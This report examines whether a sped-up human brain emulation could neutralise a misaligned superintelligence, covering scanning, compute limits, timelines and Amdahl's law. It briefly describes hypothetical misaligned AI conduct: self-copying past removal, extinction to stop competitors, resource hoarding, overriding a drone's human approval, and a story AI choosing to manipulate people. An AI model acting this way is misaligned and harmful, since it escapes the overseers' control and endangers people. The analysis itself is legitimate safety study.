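# Could a person with greatly sped-up thinking stop a misaligned superintelligence before it becomes dangerous?

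## The question, its terms and how a person could be sped up

A superintelligence is a hypothetical artificial mind that far outperforms people at every intellectual task. AI safety researchers worry that one could be misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals that conflict with what its makers, or people in general, want. They also worry that nobody could then switch it off. Most proposed remedies change the machine or restrain the companies building it. A smaller literature is about whether people could instead become capable enough to keep up.

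The scenario here is an extreme version of that idea. One person, the defender, receives a cognitive speed-up that lets them do the same thinking as before in less time. A misaligned superintelligent agent, the rival, already exists or soon will, and the defender has to neutralise it while that is still possible. Calendar time is time as the rest of the world measures it. Subjective time is time as the defender experiences it, which is calendar time multiplied by the speed-up. At a speed-up of 1,000, one week holds about 19 years of thinking. Other people's replies, experiments and physical work still take as much calendar time as before, so thinking faster cannot shorten the time the defender spends waiting for them.

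The question has no single answer because it leaves too much unspecified. It doesn't say how much faster the person thinks, and a fivefold speed-up is very different from a millionfold one. It also doesn't say when the person starts. Someone who starts a year before the AI exists can try to prevent its creation, but someone who starts a day afterwards has to find it. The AI's abilities matter too, including how fast it thinks. "Dangerous" also needs a definition, since an AI can do damage long before it is beyond anyone's control.

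Nobody seems to have published an analysis of exactly this scenario. The nearest precedent is Turchin's working draft *First human upload as AI Nanny*, which assumes that a self-improving superintelligence cannot be made safe. Turchin proposes that a computer copy of a human mind monitor the world's computers and stop dangerous AI from appearing. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel had already proposed a superintelligent "AI Nanny" for this role, but Turchin wants a human one because it would have human values, would find it hard to improve itself, and would think in ways that other people could follow. He expects little from raw speed. He estimates that running the copy 1,000 times faster would raise its performance by "roughly log(1000)", which is about threefold with base-10 logarithms and sevenfold with natural ones. This is a rule of thumb, but most writers don't estimate the gain at all.

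Unlike the defender, Turchin's guard starts work before any dangerous AI exists and has worldwide surveillance from the start. Even so, he thinks a group of people with specialised AI tools, probably inside an agency such as the US National Security Agency, is the more likely guardian, because direct uploading lags so far behind other AI.

Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, use a fault tree, a diagram that engineers use to show which failures have to combine to produce an accident. Six conditions must all hold for a catastrophe: a runaway rise to superintelligence is possible, someone builds the AI that starts it, containment fails, human attempts to make its goals safe fail, the AI does not make its own goals safe, and nobody deters it. Enhancing people is one way for containment to succeed. In the defender's scenario, most of these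 conditions already hold, so preventing a catastrophe depends mainly on containment, with a small chance that deterrence would work. Barrett and Baum also note that the technology for enhancing anyone may not exist by the time the AI does.

### Speed, quality and the deadline

Much of the vocabulary comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). It distinguishes speed superintelligence, a mind that does what a human mind can do but much faster, from quality superintelligence, a mind that thinks better than any human and not just faster. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, made nearly the same distinction in a 1993 essay. He called a human-level mind running at high speed "weak superhumanity" and a mind of a higher grade "strong superhumanity", and he thought the difference between them was profound. The sped-up person is a speed superintelligence, while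 the misaligned AI may be both kinds at once.

*On the potential of superfast minds* (2024) reproduces Bostrom's illustration of speed, in which a mind running at 10,000 times human pace reads a book in seconds and writes a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times human pace, it gets through a millennium of intellectual work in a working day. An afternoon could be enough for a thesis in philosophy or mathematics, but one that depends on growing cells or on a supervisor's comments would take longer, because the mind would have to wait for them.

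*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposed treaty, gives a reason to expect the rival to be misaligned. A modern AI system's behaviour emerges from automated training instead of being written by engineers, and the treaty argues that developers are not on track to solve the resulting alignment problem before superintelligence arrives. AIs could then cause human extinction deliberately, for instance to prevent people from building competitors, or as a side effect of pursuing goals that give human survival no particular weight. Barrett and Baum relay the well-known example of an AI whose only goal is to play good chess, which might hoard the world's resources to play better. They also cite writers who expect sufficiently intelligent minds to become cooperative of their own accord, partly for game-theoretic reasons. The scenario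 assumes that this has not happened with the rival.

The defender's deadline is the danger threshold, the point after which everyone else acting together can no longer stop the rival. Bostrom's closest term is "decisive strategic advantage", a lead in technology and other resources large enough to permit "complete world domination". The danger threshold could come first, because an agent that has copied itself onto enough machines might be impossible to remove but still unable to run the world. An AI can also do harm before it reaches either point. If it breaks into a hospital's network, it has hurt people, but engineers may still be able to shut it down. Stopping one rival in time might not be enough, because somebody could build another. This is the reason for the idea of a pivotal act, a single deliberate action that ends the danger from misaligned superintelligence for a long time.

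How soon the deadline falls depends on takeoff, the rise of AI from roughly human ability to far beyond it. *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016) describes a slow takeoff as one in which AI moves very gradually from below human level to above it. In a fast takeoff, progress reaches a critical mass somewhere around human level and then accelerates rapidly and unpredictably. Guesses about the length run from days to years. A defender who thinks 1,000 times faster than normal would have about 3,000 subjective years in a three-year takeoff and about eight in a three-day one. Eight years is still a lot of time to think, but the defender will need at least some other people to read a warning, believe it and act, and they would have only three calendar days.

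### Why it would have to be brain emulation

There are less exotic ways to improve a mind. *Why would making humans smarter help?*, a page from If Anyone Builds It that accompanies a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, treats enhancing human intelligence as the most promising of several investments to make once the world has shut down dangerous AI work. The appeal is that modestly smarter people would keep the same brain architecture and emotions as everyone else, so they would not differ from other people in motive and understanding as deeply as machines do.

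Making a person modestly smarter falls far short of making them think a thousand times faster. A single nerve impulse lasts about a millisecond, so no drug could make a neuron fire 100,000 times a second. Stimulants can help by keeping a person alert, but they don't remove this limit. An implant might speed up communication between a brain and a computer, but the brain would still think at its usual speed. Genetic selection of embryos would also take about twenty years to produce an adult who could help.

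Speeding up a person's thinking thousands of times therefore requires moving it onto different hardware. Brain emulation, or "uploading", would do this with a computer model of a particular person's brain, detailed enough to think as that person does. In principle, faster hardware would run the same person faster. Building an emulation takes a scan of the person's brain, a model of how its parts behave, and a computer that can run the model.

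### Scanning the brain

A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and 170 trillion synapses, the junctions across which neurons signal to each other. Much of what makes one person different from another is which neurons are connected and how strongly. At around 100 bits per synapse, a record of these connections would take up roughly two petabytes. That is a manageable amount to store, but the data is harder to collect. Distinguishing single synapses requires a resolution of about 15 nanometres, and the methods that reach it over any useful volume work on dead, chemically fixed tissue. The scan destroys the brain, so the defender's biological self does not survive.

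Imaging a mouse brain with electron microscopes would take about 80 microscope-years. A human brain is some 2,400 times larger, so it would take about 190,000. An alternative is expansion microscopy, in which technicians swell the tissue with a gel until its details are visible with ordinary light. At the speed of the best recent demonstration, imaging a human brain this way would take 900,000 microscope-years, but combining the same sample preparation with existing faster optics might reduce that to 16,000. Running 16,000 fairly simple microscopes for a year would be a large but not absurd industrial project, with parts costing perhaps $1–2 billion. As of 2026 the field is far from that scale. Researchers completed a wiring diagram of the adult fruit fly's brain in 2024, but there is none yet for a mouse.

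### Modelling how it works

The wiring does not show how the neurons compute. Decades-old equations describe their behavior well over milliseconds. Over hours and days, however, synapses strengthen and weaken, new ones grow, and genes switch on and off. People learn through these changes, but no one can yet write down the rules that govern them. This is partly because high-resolution imaging kills the tissue, so nobody can watch the same synapses change over a week in the necessary detail.

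Researchers have not fully simulated even the nematode worm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons and whose complete wiring diagram has been available for nearly forty years. The most advanced simulation, BAAIWorm, reproduces basic movement, but its connections are fixed, it cannot learn, and it does not copy any individual worm.

An emulation with frozen connections might be good enough for some purposes, since it would plausibly behave like the original person for seconds or minutes. It is an open question whether a mathematician uploaded in that state on the morning of an examination could still finish the paper. Such an emulation is clearly inadequate for the defender, who is meant to work for months or years of subjective time and could not build on last month's work without forming lasting memories. Small errors in the emulation's rules also matter, because sleep loss, hormones and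 common medicines all alter learning and mood through fairly minor chemical changes. An emulation with such errors might resemble someone on long-term medication or someone permanently drunk.

### Computing power, and how fast it would run

The more realistic reference model in the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* needs about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ calculations per second to run as fast as a living brain. Programmers could cut this heavily by skipping inactive synapses, because most neurons fire only a few times a second. Memory would then be the constraint, and the model would plausibly need 10,000 to 40,000 of Nvidia's H100 data-centre chips, at a total cost of $20,000 to $80,000 an hour.

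At that price, emulated people would be impractical as ordinary workers, but a government that believed in the threat could pay for a single defender. Twenty thousand chips are about 0.05% of the 40 million that the world will have by the end of 2026, according to one forecast.

Speed is the bigger problem for the scenario. The popular argument for huge speed-ups compares transistors with neurons. *Max Harms's Shortform* quotes a version of it: transistors switch billions of times a second, while even unusually fast neurons fire about a hundred times a second, so a machine could run human-quality thought 10,000 times faster even if it took 1,000 transistor operations to do the work of one nerve impulse. Harms asked what was wrong with this argument after one critic called it an "egregious error" and another called it "utterly false".

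It leaves out coordination, at least for emulations. A detailed simulation advances in steps of 0.1 milliseconds of brain time, and every chip has to finish a step before any chip starts the next. At human speed, each step can take 100 microseconds, and at *N* times human speed it can take 100/*N*. With 20,000 chips, each handles about 4.3 million neurons and needs about 11 microseconds per step for the arithmetic alone. At five times human speed the limit is 20 microseconds, which leaves a little time for passing messages between chips. At ten times human speed the limit is 10 microseconds, which is already too short. More chips would reduce the time spent on arithmetic but not on messages, and at a hundred times human speed the limit is one microsecond, about as long as a message takes to cross a network and return. At 1,000 times human speed, each step would have to finish in a tenth of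 a microsecond, in which light travels 30 metres.

Current designs suggest an emulation could run at perhaps five times human speed, far below the thousands or millions of times in the thought experiments. In practice, a 2024 simulation of 86 billion simplified neurons on 14,000 chips ran at about 1/120 of the brain's speed.

The figure of five assumes existing chips and a very detailed neuron model. Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 estimate of the computing needed to match the brain's cognitive work, about 10¹⁵ calculations per second, is hundreds of times lower than even the trimmed-down emulation would use. A model that needs less computing might therefore exist, and it might run much faster on purpose-built hardware. One way to look for it would be to train a neural network to imitate the emulation. Turchin suggests skipping the full scan and adjusting a general model of the human mind until it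 behaves like a given person, though he admits that it is unclear how to install that person's memories. Imitating what someone does over the next few seconds is probably feasible. But the defender is supposed to have years to think, and there is much less reason for confidence that a model could imitate how a person's beliefs and plans develop over that long.

### Could an emulation arrive in time?

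David Dalrymple, a researcher known as davidad, gave the most ambitious timetable in a short talk on a plan that might produce human uploads before 2040 with unlimited funding. In the dialogue *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, he spoke with Anders Sandberg, co-author of a 2008 roadmap for brain emulation, and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation. The organiser explained that uploading is appealing because it would let safety researchers run faster, whereas the usual options are to slow AI down or make the researchers more productive.

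Davidad's plan depends on being able to ignore most of the brain's chemistry. He argues that people react quickly, so individual neurons must respond even faster. In that time, chemicals can diffuse only across the tiny gap at a synapse, so all other signaling must be electrical. Voltage differences in tissue exist only across membranes. He concludes that the information processing behind thought happens in membranes and synapses, and that a scan can leave out the rest.

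He acknowledges that a picture of the brain's geometry does not reveal which proteins sit where in the membranes. Membranes contain many kinds of protein that shape the electrical signals, probably at least dozens with importantly different effects. A scanning team would have to label them with fluorescent tags, either by repeatedly washing out one set of tags and adding another, or by building multicoloured tags that work like barcodes. Davidad puts the chance that membrane proteins would be a blocker at about 70%. Thiergart raises glia, brain cells that are not neurons but influence how neurons signal, and davidad puts the chance that they would be a blocker at about 30%.

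X-rays from a particle accelerator could image a brain much faster than microscopes. Another participant in the dialogue cited an estimate of about one year of continuous work for a human brain. But X-rays can distinguish very few tags, so this method would work only if the size of a synapse reveals enough about its function. The one-year figure is also a projection. At this resolution, X-ray imaging has so far covered specks of tissue tens of microns across, at a rate that would take millions of years for a whole brain.

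The argument from reaction times has another gap. It rules out dependence on slow chemistry only for split-second thought. Learning over hours and days could still depend on it, and as far as anyone knows it does. A team could therefore capture everything on davidad's list and still produce an emulation that forgets what it learns.

Other participants worried more about the research cycle than about any single obstacle. Researchers would have to scan living tissue, simulate it, find that the simulation doesn't match the tissue, and then work out whether the fault lies in the scan, the simulation, the biology or something nobody has thought of. Davidad proposed practising on organoids, small clumps of human neurons grown in a laboratory, which researchers can record while alive and then slice and scan. Thiergart doubted that lessons from small pieces would carry over to a whole brain, and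 noted that attempts to upload the worm were still unfinished after more than ten years. AI should help with processing images and fitting models, but the group thought it would help least with building equipment, running experiments and noticing what is missing.

People close to the field forecast later dates than davidad does. Max Schons, writing alongside the 2025 report, guessed that a convincing mouse emulation would come in the 2030s and cost about a billion dollars, and that the first human one would come by the late 2040s and cost tens of billions. He put error bars of 20 to 50 years on the human date. If human-level AI arrives within the next ten or even twenty years, as many researchers now expect, it will come before human emulation.

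Some steps in building the emulation would be hard to speed up, even for that AI. Cultured neurons need one to three months to mature before experiments can begin, and working out the learning rules would take 3 to 12 months in all. Testing the method on mouse brains would add two to four months, and scanning the human another two to four. These steps mostly have to happen in order. A total of about six months is very optimistic, and more than a year is more likely. That might be soon enough if takeoff is slow, but in a fast takeoff the rival would pass the danger threshold while the neurons were still maturing.

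A rough calculation from 2026 estimates what early funding could achieve. It assumes that spending $100 million on emulation before human-level AI exists would bring the first emulation forward by only about 0.3 months, since AI would later redo most of the work anyway. The gain matters only if governments have agreed to halt AI development and the halt would have collapsed during those 0.3 months. If the halt has a constant chance *h* of collapsing each month and the emulation takes *T* months to build, the chance that saving Δ months matters is highest when *h* = 1/*T*, where it equals Δ/(*eT*). With *T* at 12, that is 0.3/(2.718 × 12), or 0.9%. The calculation lowers this to 0.3% because the actual monthly risk of collapse is unlikely to equal 1/*T*. It then multiplies by a 10% chance that emulations are useful at all, a 10% chance that world politics permits a halt, and a ten-percentage-point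 reduction in existential risk if everything works. The result is a reduction of about three in a million for the $100 million, or 0.3 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) per billion dollars.

These inputs are guesses, and raising both 10% figures to 50% would make the investment 25 times better. The assumption that a halt is in force is harder to drop. Without a halt on AI, emulation comes too late to matter. But if a halt lasts long enough for someone to build an emulation, and a secret project then breaks the halt, a defender could be ready when the rival appears. This is probably the most believable way for the scenario to happen, though the defender might think only five times faster than everybody else.

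### Could the research itself make things worse?

Some opponents of emulation research accept that a complete emulation of a person would be valuable, and even that it might be worth large risks. They argue that researchers will first learn to emulate parts of the brain, such as a single neuron's behaviour over weeks or the rule by which a patch of cortex learns. If those partial emulations capture anything that makes human brains powerful, AI companies will exploit them much sooner than emulation teams can finish a whole person. Funding emulation would then speed up the arrival of superintelligence, and the emulated person meant to stop it would never be completed.

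There is already demand for the partial results. Flourish, a company with reported funding of $500 million, employs a neuroscientist who has spoken of discovering the brain's "core algorithm". Brain recordings may also serve as training data for ordinary AI. Scanning would produce large quantities of them for decades before anyone finished emulating a person, and someone would very likely use them. Teams short of biological data are also tempted to fill the gaps with machine learning. The result works sooner but is less human, which weakens the main reason for trusting an emulation.

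The objection is stronger against some research than against other research. Better scanners might do little for AI while models of the neuron stay poor, so a cautious funder could pay for scanning but not for research into learning rules. However, a useful defender needs those rules. Sceptics of the objection can also point out that neuroscience has arguably contributed little to AI so far. Proponents answer that emulation research has not yet produced much that AI developers could use, and would become dangerous only as it began to succeed. That reply is reasonable, but it makes the objection hard to test in advance.

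Bostrom's view is similarly mixed, according to *Superintelligence 27*, an online reading group's summary of part of his book. Emulation probably lowers the risk from the first transition, to emulated minds, but a second transition to artificial superintelligence would still follow, and the effect on total risk is unclear. Promoting emulation looks better to someone who is pessimistic about people solving the control problem unaided and less worried about AI that borrows parts of the brain's design.

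On present evidence, nobody should count on a defender existing in time, least of all one who thinks thousands of times faster than other people. Whether such a person could exist is separate from what they could accomplish, so from here on this report assumes that the scan has worked, the emulation learns and remembers as the original person did, and the hardware runs it as fast as the scenario requires.

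## How much a speed-up shortens the work

At 365 times normal speed, the defender gets a year of thinking time every day. At 1,000 times, they get about 82 years every month, and at a million times, about 2,700 years every day. Delays stretch by the same factor for the defender, so a short wait for someone's answer can last weeks or decades.

| Speed-up | One day holds | A 30-day month holds | An hour's wait lasts |
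|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 days | 5 months | 5 hours |
| 365 | 1 year | 30 years | 15 days |
| 1,000 | 2.7 years | 82 years | 6 weeks |
| 1,000,000 | 2,700 years | 82,000 years | 114 years |

The table shows only how many hours the defender would have for thought, not whether anyone could bear that much time. How much sooner the defender finishes depends on how much of the job is thinking.

### Does faster hardware mean faster thought?

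The largest speed-up in common use is 10 million, the raw ratio of transistor speed to neuron speed. This ratio ignores the many transistor operations needed to do the work of one nerve impulse. A popular explanation of the danger from AI combines the figure with a slow-motion film in which people waiting on a station platform hardly move. Viewers then imagine AI systems deciding and acting 10 million times faster than people for a year, which gives the systems 10 million subjective years. The inventor of this explanation tried it on about 30 people and showed the film to half of them. Those who saw it seemed to spend much longer thinking up their own ways for things to go wrong.

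The film's frame rates suggest that it runs only about 26 times slower than life, so a fairly modest speed-up is enough to make other people look like statues. The defender would see everyone this way, including the people whose help they need.

The first of two objections to the figure of 10 million is that a chip's clock speed is a poor guide to how fast anything thinks. Erdil (2024), in *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, calculates the speed of a language model running on Nvidia's A100 chip. The chip's clock ticks about once a nanosecond, but a matrix multiplication, the basic operation in these models, takes at least 4.5 microseconds, and one that uses the chip efficiently takes about 100 microseconds. A typical model performs around 200 of them in sequence for each token (a word or part of a word). That takes 20 milliseconds, so the model produces 50 tokens a second,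 not far from human reading speed. The chip can serve many users in those 20 milliseconds, but this doesn't speed up any single line of thought, because each token depends on the ones before it.

An engineer who designs systems for AI chips replied that this speed results from companies saving money on silicon, not from a physical limit. With a dedicated circuit for each of a model's 175 billion connections, a manufacturer would need about 310,000 times as much silicon as is in one H100 chip, but the model could run one to two million times faster than a brain. Another participant objected that light would take too long to cross such a large piece of silicon. The engineer answered that designers would split it into perhaps 10,000 chips with optical links between them. He also conceded that a millionfold speed-up would have little use, because cameras cannot gather light that quickly and the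 physical world would limit research at much lower speeds.

All this concerns language models, which are far simpler than a brain emulation, but it does mean that the superintelligence won't necessarily think millions of times faster than people. In one forecast, based on trends in model size and chips, human-level AI thinks about five times as fast as a human, with a plausible range of half to twenty times. Operators could raise that speed considerably by having each chip do less work in parallel.

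The other objection is that faster thinking doesn't speed up physical action. An AI that takes control of a military drone can skip the human approval the drone normally needs before it fires, but the drone's motors are no faster than before. Moving the drone 100 times faster would take at least 10,000 times the energy, because kinetic energy rises with the square of speed. A fast mind can partly compensate by doing many slow things at once. At 1,000 times normal speed, the defender could in principle hold hundreds of telephone conversations at the same time and consider every sentence carefully, though each conversation would still take as long as the other person needed.

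### Why waiting sets the limit

Computer engineers have a formula for this problem, known as Amdahl's law. Suppose that thinking takes up a share *f* of a plan's duration and waiting takes up the remaining 1 − *f*. Speeding thinking up *k* times cuts its share to *f*/*k* and leaves the waiting unchanged. The plan then takes

(1 − *f*) + *f*/*k*

of its old duration, and the overall gain is 1 divided by this amount. As *k* grows, *f*/*k* shrinks towards zero and the gain approaches 1/(1 − *f*). A plan that is 75% thinking can therefore never go more than four times faster. At 90% thinking the limit is ten times, and at 99% it is a hundred.

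The first increases in thinking speed bring most of the benefit. In the plan that is 75% thinking, a threefold speed-up in thinking makes the whole plan twice as fast, which is half the fourfold maximum. A 27-fold speed-up makes it 3.6 times as fast, or 90% of the maximum. Further increases, even to a millionfold and beyond, can add at most the remaining 10%.

Amdahl (1967) made the original argument without equations. He was arguing for single-processor computers over linking many computers together. About 40% of executed instructions were housekeeping, such as managing data, and apparently had to run in sequence. Designers might halve that share but were very unlikely to cut it to a third of its size. The machine could therefore run only about five to seven times faster, however many processors they added.

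Two decades later, Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, reported results that seemed to break the rule. His team at Sandia National Laboratories ran three programs on 1,024 processors. Between 0.4% and 0.8% of the work was sequential, so the formula limits the gain to roughly 110 to 200 times, but the team measured gains of 1,016 to 1,021. This is because people with a bigger computer usually run a larger problem in the same time, rather than the same problem faster, and the sequential part hardly grows.

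The defender could use a speed-up in this way too. Someone thinking at 1,000 times normal speed who waits a month for a reply has 82 years of thinking time to prepare for every possible answer. That might produce a better plan, but the reply won't arrive any sooner. When the deadline is fixed, Amdahl's formula determines whether the defender finishes in time, while Gustafson's point is about how much extra work they can do before then.

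### A year of thought every day

In the essay *The Hyperbolic Time Chamber & Brain Emulation*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern considers a chamber from the anime series *Dragon Ball Z*, where a year passes inside for each day outside and the door opens once a day. Gwern asks what people in the real world would do with this 365-fold speed-up, and how useful the isolated thinking time would be in practice.

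He finds surprisingly few uses. Nothing can enter or leave during the year, so the occupants have to bring all their food, medicine, books and equipment. A researcher whose hard drive fails without a backup may have wasted the whole stay, and one who needs an answer by email has to wait until the door opens. Nobody outside can point out mistakes, so a researcher can easily spend months on a bad idea or reinvent something standard in another field. A group would catch some of these errors, but its members could also persuade each other of new ones. The occupants also age, so someone who earned a dozen doctorates in a few weeks of calendar time would still have spent the best years of their life on them.

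The chamber would be most useful in races, where finishing first is very valuable. A hedge fund might send in its analysts for a year of research and beat its competitors to the result the next day. Google might send in the core programmers of Android, its phone software, to clear a backlog of bugs. But other people would still have to test the programmers' work, review it and send it to customers, so Amdahl's law would apply. Medical research would gain less. Nobody could run a clinical trial on outside patients from inside the chamber, and even combining published studies would be hard, because researchers often have to write to the original authors for missing numbers. Gwern compares the chamber to modafinil, a drug that lets people skip a night's sleep. The drug is convenient for some people but has not changed the world.

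The defender is in a race, which is one of the situations where the chamber would help most. Gwern also thinks that an emulated mind would escape most of the chamber's drawbacks. It could stay online. At 365 times normal speed, a web page that loads in one second would seem to take six minutes, but that is much shorter than the chamber's wait of up to a year, and the emulation could work on something else or slow itself down in the meantime. It could rely on the outside world's power stations and chip factories, and change itself in ways a biological person can't. It would not age, so the dozen doctorates would not use up the best years of its life. He suspects that people who see little value in fast thinking are picturing someone locked in the chamber.

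Emulation compares less favourably in one respect, because it speeds up only the mind, while everything inside the chamber speeds up together. The few good uses that Gwern finds for the chamber include maturing wine, studying ageing in primates and running long calculations that cannot be divided among several machines. An emulation's laboratory animals would still age at the normal rate, and its computers would seem 365 times slower to it.

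### A fast mind with slow computers

Another, more extreme thought experiment imagines a mind that runs a million times faster than a human one and wakes up in a simulated room. For this mind, a subjective year passes about every 30 seconds of real time. The room is dark because no graphics chip can draw 60 million frames a second. A gigahertz workstation feels like a kilohertz one, and compiling even a simple program takes a subjective year. A fast internet connection feels like a dial-up modem from the early 1990s. Designing a new processor or working out how proteins fold is hopeless.

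The mind can still read and write, so it could master psychology, philosophy and marketing from text alone and then produce a book every 30 seconds. In the original story the mind is an AI, which concludes that influencing people is a better use of its time than engineering. The defender could try the same approach, but people would still read at normal speed. If a book takes eight hours to read, the defender would wait about 900 subjective years for the first person to finish it.

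Some readers of the story thought it exaggerated the difficulty. They argued that a mind with that much time could learn to spread its programs across thousands of processors, and could do the work of a large software team without having to coordinate with anyone. This objection is fair for jobs that divide into independent pieces, but not for a calculation in which each step needs the result of the previous one.

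The problem is milder at 1,000 times normal speed, but it remains. To the defender, a three-gigahertz processor would feel like a three-megahertz one, roughly the speed of a home computer around 1980, and a 30-second compile would take more than eight subjective hours. The defender could read, draft and reason about the rival's likely goals at full speed, but searching a large company's network logs for signs of the rival would take as much clock time as it would for anyone else with the same computers. The defender would therefore spend some of what an ordinary person counts as a day's thinking waiting for computers.

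### A 24-month plan

In an example invented for this report, a plan takes 24 months at normal speed: 18 of thinking, 2 of waiting for evidence about the rival, 3 of winning help from other people and 1 of action. Faster thinking cannot shorten the last three stages, which total 6 months.

At 1,000 times normal speed, the 18 months of thinking take about 13 hours, so the plan takes 6 months and 13 hours. At a million times, the thinking takes 47 seconds. Going from a thousandfold to a millionfold speed-up would be an enormous engineering achievement, but it would shorten the plan by only about 13 hours.

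The defender succeeds at either speed, with almost a month to spare, if the rival needs seven months to reach the danger threshold, and fails at either speed if it needs five. The minimum speed-up is the thinking time divided by the deadline minus the waiting time. For a seven-month deadline, that is 18/(7 − 6), or 18 times. A deadline of six and a half months requires 36 times, and no speed-up is enough for a deadline of six months or less, because the waiting alone takes six months. At the fivefold speed-up that current emulation designs suggest, the plan would take 9.6 months.

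The result depends on how much of the 18 months counted as thinking time is actually spent thinking. Suppose a tenth of it is spent waiting for computers to finish. This adds 1.8 months that faster thinking cannot shorten, so the plan takes 7.8 months at 1,000 times normal speed. The defender would miss the seven-month deadline even with a faster mind.

The defender could also shorten the wait by looking for help while the evidence was still coming in. The two months of waiting for evidence would then fit inside the three months of winning help, and the plan would take four months and 13 hours, soon enough even for the five-month deadline. But people may want to see the evidence before they agree to help.

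*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues more generally that AI could produce a century's worth of technological progress in under ten years, even though experiments take time. When thought is abundant and experiments are scarce, researchers can put more effort into choosing the most informative experiment, learn more from old data and replace some physical tests with simulations. The defender could do the same on a smaller scale. After months of subjective thought, the defender might find that one measurement would settle whether a suspicious program was the rival, or that somebody had already made it. That could shorten the two months of waiting for evidence, but it is harder to see how it would make a government decide in a tenth of the usual time.

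### Who gains more from thinking faster?

Greenblatt and Lifland's *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* offers a useful check on strict readings of Amdahl's law, which can make speed look almost worthless. It describes three imaginary AI companies with the same total computing power. NormalCorp resembles a future leading AI company. SlowCorp has a fiftieth of NormalCorp's working time, a fifth of its staff and no researchers of above-average ability. AutomatedCorp has 50 times NormalCorp's working time and 50 times its staff, all of them world-class.

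Most people would expect SlowCorp to do much worse than NormalCorp. Greenblatt and Lifland guess that NormalCorp could match SlowCorp's progress in at most a tenth of the time. If losing speed, staff and talent does so much damage, gaining them should help a great deal, unless today's companies happen to be at the point where further gains stop mattering. Greenblatt and Lifland guess that AutomatedCorp would make progress about 20 times faster than NormalCorp. These figures are intuitions, not measurements, and part of AutomatedCorp's gain would come from having more and better researchers rather than from faster thinking.

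The same test gives a different result for the defender. If the defender thought 50 times slower than normal, the 24-month plan would take 906 months, or about 38 times as long. If they thought 50 times faster, it would take 6.4 months, which is less than four times as fast. The gap arises because the plan includes six months of waiting, which the defender's thinking speed doesn't change. Greenblatt and Lifland are sceptical that research on AI algorithms has such a strong bottleneck, but the defender's plan has one because it depends on other people.

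This puts the defender at a disadvantage if the rival can grow more capable mainly by improving its own software, because most of that work is thinking and computing, which extra speed shortens a lot. A rival that had to build factories or persuade people before it became unstoppable would also face waiting times, so the contest would be more even.

### How fast the deadline approaches

The deadline, treated so far as a fixed number of months, depends on how far the rival is from the danger threshold when the defender starts and on how quickly the rival improves. A simple model treats the rival's ability as a single number that has to double *n* times to reach the threshold. If each doubling takes *d* months, the deadline is *nd* months away.

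Suppose the rival's ability doubles every four months. If it is seven months from the threshold, it has 1.75 doublings to go, so it must become about 3.4 times more capable. If its ability doubled every month instead, it would reach the threshold in 1.75 months, or about 53 days. The defender needs six months and 13 hours, and so would be more than four months too late.

In the model, how early the defender has to start also depends on how fast the rival's ability doubles. The waiting takes six months, so if each doubling takes four months, at least one and a half doublings must remain when the defender starts. The rival can by then have about a third of the ability it needs to become unstoppable. If each doubling takes one month, more than six must remain, so the defender has to start when the rival has less than a sixty-fourth of that ability. At that stage the rival might look like an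 ordinary product, and few people would see a reason to help.

Other people also become relatively slower as the rival speeds up. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* calls this "asymmetric acceleration". When technology advances ten times faster and people do not speed up, it is as if everyone were awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. At that pace, the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 would have lasted 31 hours. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, believed that a decision forced within 24 hours would have been quite different and much riskier. In such a crisis, the defender would have plenty of time to think but would still need help from officials who did not.

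The doubling time may shorten as AI takes over more of the research that produces better AI. If the first doubling took four months and each later one took half as long as the last, six doublings would take less than eight months instead of 24. The defender in the example would still finish in time, but somebody working at normal speed would not.

METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, spent 11 weeks examining internal data at the AI company Anthropic. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports METR's estimate that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's range is 1.3 to 3 times, and its best guess is that AI assistance with the research accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. If a rival's progress also doubled in speed, a seven-month deadline would shrink to three and a half months.

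Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) describes serious limits to METR's estimate. Anthropic removed from the public report most of the evidence that METR found most useful, so outsiders have to rely heavily on METR's judgement. The index behind the estimate covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress in the next 12 months but had little confidence in that conclusion.

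The rival's starting point is harder to estimate than its rate of improvement. METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured by the time a person would need, that an AI can complete with a given probability. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data, allowing for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons were much less certain, and one plausible systematic error would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. In the simple model, an error of that size equals 1.2 doublings, or almost five months if each doubling takes four months. A defender who believed the rival was seven months from the threshold might have little more than two months.

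*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities most relevant to speeding up AI research are becoming harder to measure as they grow. The same abilities would let a rival shorten its own doubling time.

The error could also be in the defender's favour. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally, where tasks are messier than in METR's tests. Between June and October 2026, the length of real tasks that OpenAI's systems completed 80% of the time grew much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's trend predicted. If the rival's ability took seven months to double instead of four, the 1.75 doublings in the example would take about a year. The defender could then finish the plan with only a fivefold speed-up.

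## Whether faster thinking can match better thinking

The 24-month plan was based on the assumption that 18 months of ordinary thought would produce the right answer. But the speed-up doesn't make the defender any smarter, while the rival may be both faster and smarter. The defender might be unable to solve some problems, however long they worked.

Extra time gives the defender more attempts at a problem. Suppose each attempt has a chance *p* of succeeding, whatever happened in the others. The chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

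1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

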